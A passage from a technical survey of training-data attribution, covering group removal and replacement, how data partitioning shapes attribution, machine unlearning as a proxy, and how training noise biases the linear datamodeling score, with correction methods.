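Li and colleagues point out that removing data without adding epochs also reduces the number of updates, so these changes aren't due only to content. But the two columns involve the same number of updates, so the 17-point gap in the last row must come from which blocks they removed.

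In the middle column, the average effect per block fell about thirtyfold from the first row to the last, partly because blocks further down the ranking have lower scores. The experiment also distinguished poorly between attribution methods. At 25%, removing LoGRA's top blocks raised perplexity by 12.71, compared with 13.11 for LoRIF's. Two lists that each contain a quarter of the data can share many blocks even if the methods rank them differently.

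These groups were lists built for one query, and a real source or domain is usually much more mixed. Training from scratch without parts of a corpus also takes so much computation that researchers often use small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), for instance, trains transformers with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. It looks for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without being direct examples of it, then retrains without groups of those sentences.

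Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe a case in which whole documents were too large a unit. Coalson and others used influence functions to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter language model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%.

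The document scores had mixed toxic passages with ordinary function words and a few odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers instead penalised small clusters of suspect tokens during training, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, and the model stayed about as fluent. So a better unit of attribution can be smaller than the usual one as well as larger.

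### Removing a domain or replacing it

Removing one document from a million barely shortens training. Removing a domain that makes up a tenth of the data shortens it by a tenth, unless the developer fills the gap. These invented losses show how much the choice can matter:

| Training data | Loss on a coding question | Loss on a news question |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and code, 100 billion tokens | 1.00 | 2.00 |
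| Code removed, 90 billion tokens | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| Code replaced with web text, 100 billion tokens | 1.38 | 1.97 |

The code helps on the coding question whichever comparison we make. On the news question, removing the code raises the loss by 0.02, while replacing it with the same amount of additional web text lowers the loss by 0.03. So for that question, the code is better than no data but worse than more web text.

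If $G$ is the domain and $R$ its replacement, the effect of the swap is

$$\underbrace{f(D \setminus G) - f(D)}_{\text{removal}} \; + \; \underbrace{f\big((D \setminus G) \cup R\big) - f(D \setminus G)}_{\text{addition}}.$$

A developer deciding how to spend a fixed budget of training tokens needs the whole expression. Someone who wants to know what an existing model gained from the domain may care only about the effect of removing it. They still have to choose between keeping the number of epochs fixed, which gives fewer updates, and keeping the number of updates fixed, which repeats the remaining data more often.

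Matlin and colleagues treat removing data, changing their weight slightly and replacing part of the mixture as different counterfactuals, and warn against using an estimate of one for another. They also cite studies in which models trained on filtered web text eventually did worse than models trained on unfiltered text, because the filtered pool was small and was repeated too many times. The text that the filter rejected was less useful than fresh good text but more useful than repeating the good text again.

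First-order estimates can make swapping one helpful domain for another look too attractive. They tend to understate the effect of removing a group and, as Koh and colleagues note, to overstate the effect of adding one.

### The answer depends on how we divide the data

Suppose two publishers each have one article about a flood and one about an election, and a model can answer a question about the flood from either flood article. If we group the articles by publisher, removing either group has no effect, because the other publisher's flood article remains. If we group them by subject, the flood articles have the whole effect, even though the training data and the model are the same.

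A source's importance depends on how the training data is partitioned, but the effect of removing a group is well defined once the partition is fixed. Grouping articles by publisher measures what happens when one publisher withdraws its articles, while grouping them by event measures what happens when nobody covers a flood. Both results can be correct, but someone could choose between the partitions after seeing them. A developer who wanted to show that no publisher mattered could group by publisher, and a publisher could ask for a different grouping.

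This problem gets worse when data providers are paid. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, describe "shell company attacks", in which a provider splits its data into several groups to raise its total valuation. For example, suppose publisher A has two articles about the flood, publisher B has one, and any one article is sufficient. If A moves one of its articles to a second company, its total share under the Shapley value rises from half to two thirds. A seller who lists a second copy would gain the same amount, but A hasn't copied or added anything. They propose a version of the group value designed to resist such splitting.

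Letting an algorithm choose the groups doesn't make the partition neutral. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained language models on invented encyclopedia articles and tested whether attribution methods could find the article behind an answer. They counted paraphrases of an article as the same source, but they also wrote "anti-documents" on the same topic and in the same style, without the facts that the answer required. An algorithm that groups by topic or wording would probably put an article and its anti-document together, although only one of them supports the answer. (The test measures whether a method finds the right source and doesn't remove any data.)

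*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds the grouping into the model. Each prediction is mostly a mixture of a few learned prototypes, and training keeps each prototype close to a neighbourhood of training examples. Suppressing a prototype can remove a behaviour without retraining. This shows what the finished model uses, but a model trained without the examples near that prototype might have learned the behaviour from others. The prototypes also start from random values, so another seed could produce different groups.

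### Groups that are too large or overlap

A large group may have a clear effect and still explain very little. If a model retrained without any news text can no longer answer questions about an event, the developer learns little more than that the news covered it. She can narrow down the source by splitting the group in half, retraining without each half, and repeating this with the half whose removal has the effect. If one document out of 1,024 is responsible, ten rounds of halving will find it, and removing the half that contains it will have the same effect in every round.

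This search fails in two common cases. If many documents each contribute a little, the effect shrinks as the group gets smaller, and detecting it takes more runs. In the earlier example, 8 runs per arm were enough for 20 photographs with the same direction of effect, but detecting the effect of five of them would take 128. If both halves of a group contain the fact, removing either half changes nothing, so the search stops at a group that may still contain hundreds of documents.

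Domains also overlap, since a page can be both a news report and a text about medicine. A developer can still measure each domain's effect by retraining once without any pages about medicine and once without any news reports, but adding the two effects counts medical news twice. Koh and colleagues avoided double counting among labelling functions by making a copy of a sentence for each function that labelled it and dividing the sentence's weight equally among the copies. If three functions labelled a sentence, removing one left two thirds of its weight in place, so they measured the effect of losing the function's labels rather than the sentences themselves.

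Removing a large group also changes the model too much for first-order estimates to be accurate. But there are usually few large groups, so the developer can often measure their effects directly by retraining without each one. For 15 sources, this takes only 16 runs per seed, including the one with all the data.

When even this takes too much compute, machine unlearning is a possible substitute. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image generator trained on all the data and fine-tunes it to forget one group, such as an artistic style, while a second term in the loss keeps its behaviour on the remaining data close to the original. A group's score is the resulting drop in how well the model fits a generated image. One such model per group is enough to score any number of images. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified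 the main contributing group more reliably than similarity or scores for single training images did.

For large generators, Murata and colleagues use retrained models as the standard. These models start from pretrained weights, so they keep anything the generator learned about a style in pretraining. Unlearning can also hide knowledge without removing it. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressed behaviour came back after training on unrelated facts, and others in which unlearning damaged related knowledge.

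### Judging attribution by the next training run

Matlin and colleagues think the main use of attribution should be to find which properties make data worth training on. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run it describes, but a property, such as a kind of structure that helps a model learn a skill, can guide the choice of new documents. They therefore want to group text by why it helped rather than by where it came from. They want developers to trace an ability to its sources, propose a property that explains why those sources helped, and test that explanation by changing the data in a small training run before a large one.

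Matlin and colleagues require a selection rule found through attribution to beat methods that need less computation, such as filtering by perplexity or with a quality classifier, on a corpus it wasn't developed on. Both approaches get the same total computation, including any used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if such rules don't perform better. They report no experiments, so the question is open.

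This standard avoids many disputes about the correct unit, because the best partition is the one that leads to better models. But it tests attribution as a guide to future training, and a rule can pass while misidentifying the data that shaped an earlier model. A domain from which an earlier model learned to write code may add nothing to the next one if the new corpus already contains enough code. Matlin and colleagues recognise this and ask for separate evidence for claims about past models and claims about future training.

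## How can an attribution method be scored against a noisy target?

Training noise in the retrained models limits how well even perfect attribution scores can do, on the LDS as well as on single removals.

Park and colleagues proposed the LDS because they found the usual checks unsatisfactory. Judging the top-ranked images by eye is subjective, since two images can look alike without one affecting how the model treats the other. Results on tasks such as finding wrong labels may not carry over to other uses. The LDS tests predictions about retraining directly, but Park and colleagues estimate that it requires training 100 to 500 models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this is too much computation for someone who only wants to tune a method's settings.

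Vary and colleagues studied where errors in the score arise. They trained a ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, for a total of 12,000 networks. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text, using 400 random halves and 20 seeds for each. With this many models, they could check how much the score from a small evaluation differs from the score from a large one.

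### How training noise lowers the score

For one query, let $F(S)$ be the expected measurement after training on the subset $S$, and let $G(S)$ be the method's prediction, which is the sum of the scores of the examples in $S$. The experimenter observes only an average over $R$ seeds, which equals $F(S)$ plus noise. If the noise in one run has variance $\sigma^2$, and $F$ has variance $\sigma_F^2$ across subsets, the averages have variance $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma^2/R$.

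The noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the target unchanged. It only enlarges the denominator of the correlation:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G, F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + L/R}}, \qquad L = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise. Using more subsets doesn't help, because $\rho_R$ is already the value for infinitely many. The earlier ceiling for single removals follows the same rule.

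Vary and colleagues estimated $L$ for every query. For a query with the median ratio, a perfect method would reach these correlations:

| Model and dataset | Median $L$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

(These are ordinary correlations. The LDS uses ranks, which would lower them by up to 0.02 if the data follow bell curves.)

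On CIFAR-10, changing the seed shifts the result for a typical query about 1.9 times as much as changing which half of the data the model is trained on. The two language models are less noisy, probably in part because every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

Noise lowers every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor, so it seldom changes which method ranks first on a single benchmark. Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable. With one seed, a correlation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 is 84% of the maximum for that benchmark in the table, while 0.45 on QNLI is only 49% of its maximum.

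*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a useful reference point, the score of "Exact Retraining", which retrains one model on each subset and uses its output as the prediction. A good attribution method could beat this score, because each retrained model has noise of its own. For the typical CIFAR-10 query and a five-seed target, Exact Retraining would score about 0.48 × 0.77, or 0.37.

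The ratio also depends on the size of the subsets. If effects add up, the signal variance $\sigma_F^2$ is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data in each subset. Keeping 99% of the data instead of half makes the signal variance about 25 times smaller. If the noise stayed the same, $L$ on CIFAR-10 would rise to about 87, and a perfect method would score 0.23 with five seeds. *Better Hessians Matter* warns that subsets can be too small to give a signal, and by this calculation they can also be too large.

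### Estimating the noise from two seeds

Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise, but with a fixed number of training runs it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best balance between seeds and subsets, the error of plain averaging shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the total number of runs. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many runs.

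A researcher can also measure the noise and correct the score for it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 query has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3.43, and a method's true correlation is 0.60. Averaging two seeds per subset halves the noise variance, so the averages have variance $1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715$, and the measured correlation is only 0.36. Two models trained on the same subset differ only because of noise, so half their squared difference, averaged over subsets, estimates the noise variance of 3.43. Subtracting half of this estimate from 2.715 leaves the signal variance of 1. The researcher then multiplies the measured correlation by $\sqrt{2.715/1}$ to recover 0.60.

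With a fixed number of seeds per subset, the error of this estimate shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate had much less bias with two seeds than the uncorrected estimate had with twenty.

Vary and colleagues also report that the method needs two to five times fewer retrainings to reproduce the conventional five-seed score, including its bias, so that new results are comparable with published ones. They estimate the noise-free correlation from two seeds and divide it by $\sqrt{1 + L/5}$. No such saving can be calculated for the noise-free score, because five-seed averages converge to the wrong value however many subsets one adds.

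The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The retrained models and the attribution scores must use independent seeds. A researcher who computes scores from the same models that serve as the target breaks this rule.
- The proofs also treat the results for different subsets as independent. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues reused each seed for all the subsets. They subtracted each seed's average to remove the shared part of the noise, but this may not remove all the dependence.
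- Converting an ordinary correlation to a rank correlation requires the predictions and expected measurements to follow a joint bell curve. In 220 settings, the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006, although the language-model data showed some departures from that shape.

Subtracting one noisy estimate from another can also give a signal variance near or below zero, which would make the corrected score blow up. To prevent this, Vary and colleagues kept the signal variance in their experiments at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This leaves part of the bias in place when $L/R$ exceeds 3, which with two seeds means any query with $L$ above 6. The median $L$ on CIFAR-10 is 3.43, so some queries there may well be that noisy.

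### Noisy scores and too few subsets

Attribution scores also vary from one trained model to the next, and some methods add more noise through random projections. If $c$ is the ratio of this noise to the signal in the predictions, the noise left after averaging scores over $E$ models lowers the correlation by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{1 + c/E}$. Two sets of scores are usually enough to estimate $c$ and forecast the LDS of a larger average. The forecasts by Vary and colleagues were within 0.008 of the measured values, though single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five sets.

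Noise in a method's scores should be treated differently from noise in the target. Training noise in the retrained models is not an error in the method, but someone with only one model gets the noisy scores, and a correlation that hasn't been corrected for score noise measures how accurate those scores are. For example, Li and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.397 for single removals using scores averaged over 50 models, so a user with one model should probably expect a lower correlation.

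Using too few subsets also biases a rank correlation. With $M$ subsets and no ties, its expected value is

$$\frac{(M-2)\,\rho_s + 3\tau}{M+1},$$

where $\rho_s$ is the rank correlation over all possible subsets, and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which counts how often the predictions put two subsets in the right order. Kendall's correlation is usually the smaller of the two. If the ordinary correlation is 0.50 and the data follow a bell curve, $\rho_s$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. An evaluation with four subsets then gives 0.39 on average, and one with 100 gives 0.478. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, since it affects them all.

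A formula from 1948 corrects it by combining the two measured correlations:

$$\hat\rho_s^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_s - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate a score as 96 without it, and four subsets came within about 3% of the score from all 300. But those evaluations averaged over 2,000 queries and used 40 seeds per subset, so four subsets required 160 trained networks.

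### What a high LDS shows

Even after correction for noise, the LDS estimates only how well a method ranks the average results of training on random subsets.

Suppose a training set contains five identical copies of an example, any one of which raises the measurement by 1, and 10,000 other examples that each raise or lower it by 0.02. Over random halves, the other examples give the measurement a standard deviation of 1, and all five copies are absent only about once in 32 draws. Four methods score the 10,000 examples correctly and differ only on the copies. Without training noise, they perform as follows:

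| Score given to each copy | Correlation over random halves | Fall after removing the five highest-scored examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (leave-one-out effect) | 0.985 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 (best linear fit) | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 (equal shares) | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 (full credit to each) | 0.708 | 1.00 |

The first method completely misses the group with the largest effect, which lowers its correlation by only 0.003. Sharing the credit equally gives a slightly lower correlation than giving the copies no credit. The last method has by far the worst correlation, but its top five examples are exactly the ones that matter when removed together. A researcher who wants to find such groups would choose a poor method by relying on the first column of results.

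Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which the LDS fails altogether. A model succeeds if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the values add up to a prediction of 1/2 for every pair of groups, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. Because the prediction never varies, its correlation with the actual results is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exact.

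They recommend scoring a datamodel that includes interactions by its own predictions rather than by sums of individual scores. In an arithmetic task with eight groups of training data, a kernel regression's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.39 when they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group.

Correlations also ignore scale, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged, but the relative sizes of the scores still matter. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that a single badly inflated score can spoil the LDS, because it dominates the sum for every subset that contains the example.

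### Scoring changes in the whole distribution

The LDS uses averages over seeds, so it can't show whether a method predicts changes in spread. For their distributional LDS, Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead measure how much the distribution of outputs changes when models are trained on each random subset rather than the full data, using Wasserstein distance or the change in variance. They compute the same quantity from the attribution method's predicted outputs, then correlate the two rankings of the subsets.

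This revealed differences that did not show up in the ordinary LDS. Influence functions with the full Hessian and with a simplified, block-diagonal one scored similarly on averages but differently on the Wasserstein version. Multiplying EK-FAC's estimates by a constant to correct their scale slightly raised the Wasserstein and variance scores but left the ordinary score unchanged, because that score does not depend on scale.

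A higher Wasserstein score can therefore come from better scaling rather than a better prediction of spread. Because the distance has no sign, it also can't distinguish a predicted rise from an equal fall. The ordinary LDS can, so the two scores should be reported together, with the variance version for readers interested only in spread.

Distributional scores also take many runs, and the corrections from Vary and colleagues apply only to averages.

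### Testing only on clear effects

Nguyen and colleagues would evaluate and use attribution methods only on low-noise pairs, where the effect of removing the example clearly exceeds the training noise. Finding these pairs requires retraining many times without each example.

The attribution scores can't identify these pairs reliably. In the MNIST experiment with varied initial weights, Grad-Cos scores had a mean p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident, since the scores looked clear even when the true effects were not. For the other gradient-based methods, the spread of the scores did correlate with the spread of the retraining effects, but selecting pairs by the methods' p-values still gave different pairs than selecting them by the retraining p-values.

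Selecting pairs by their measured effects also exaggerates those effects. In the earlier example, where the noise was 20 times the effect, a pair tested with 50 runs per arm would pass only if chance made its measured effect about eight times its true size. The experimenter should therefore choose the pairs with one set of runs and score the methods on another.

Even then, the test only checks whether a method gives high scores to examples that matter. Every pair in the test has a clear effect, so a method that also gives high scores to thousands of irrelevant examples could pass.

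With enough computation, one can keep all the pairs and average out the noise over many seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did this for a small network on UCI Concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects on a query was close to zero with few seeds, but approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds per removal. The method was therefore good, at least on that small problem, and the low correlation with few seeds was due to noise.

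### Removing the top of the list

Another test retrains the model without the highest-ranked examples and compares the result with removing a random group of the same size. The random group shows how much of the change comes from having less data and fewer updates. Removing the top examples together means the result includes all the interactions among them, so this test detected the five copies that the correlation missed.

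A clear difference from the random group shows that the method can find a set of examples that matter jointly, but not that each member matters, that the scores are the right size, or that the rest of the ranking is accurate.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a variant called the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the model's prediction for the query flips. Training noise can easily produce a flip. Suppose a model trained on all the data classifies a photograph correctly in 90% of runs, and the experimenter removes groups of ten different sizes, retraining once with a new seed for each. Even if none of the removals has any effect, the chance of at least one flip is 65%. To avoid mistaking noise for an effect, the experimenter can retrain several times at each size and compare the share of wrong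 predictions with the share after removing random groups of the same size.

Removing random groups is also a weak baseline. The top 500 images for a photograph of a cat may nearly all be cats, and removing any 500 cats probably hurts the prediction more than removing 500 random images. A stricter control is to remove random images of the same class, or the images most similar to the query in the network's last hidden layer. If the attribution method does no better than that, its gradients and curvature have added nothing to a simple similarity search.
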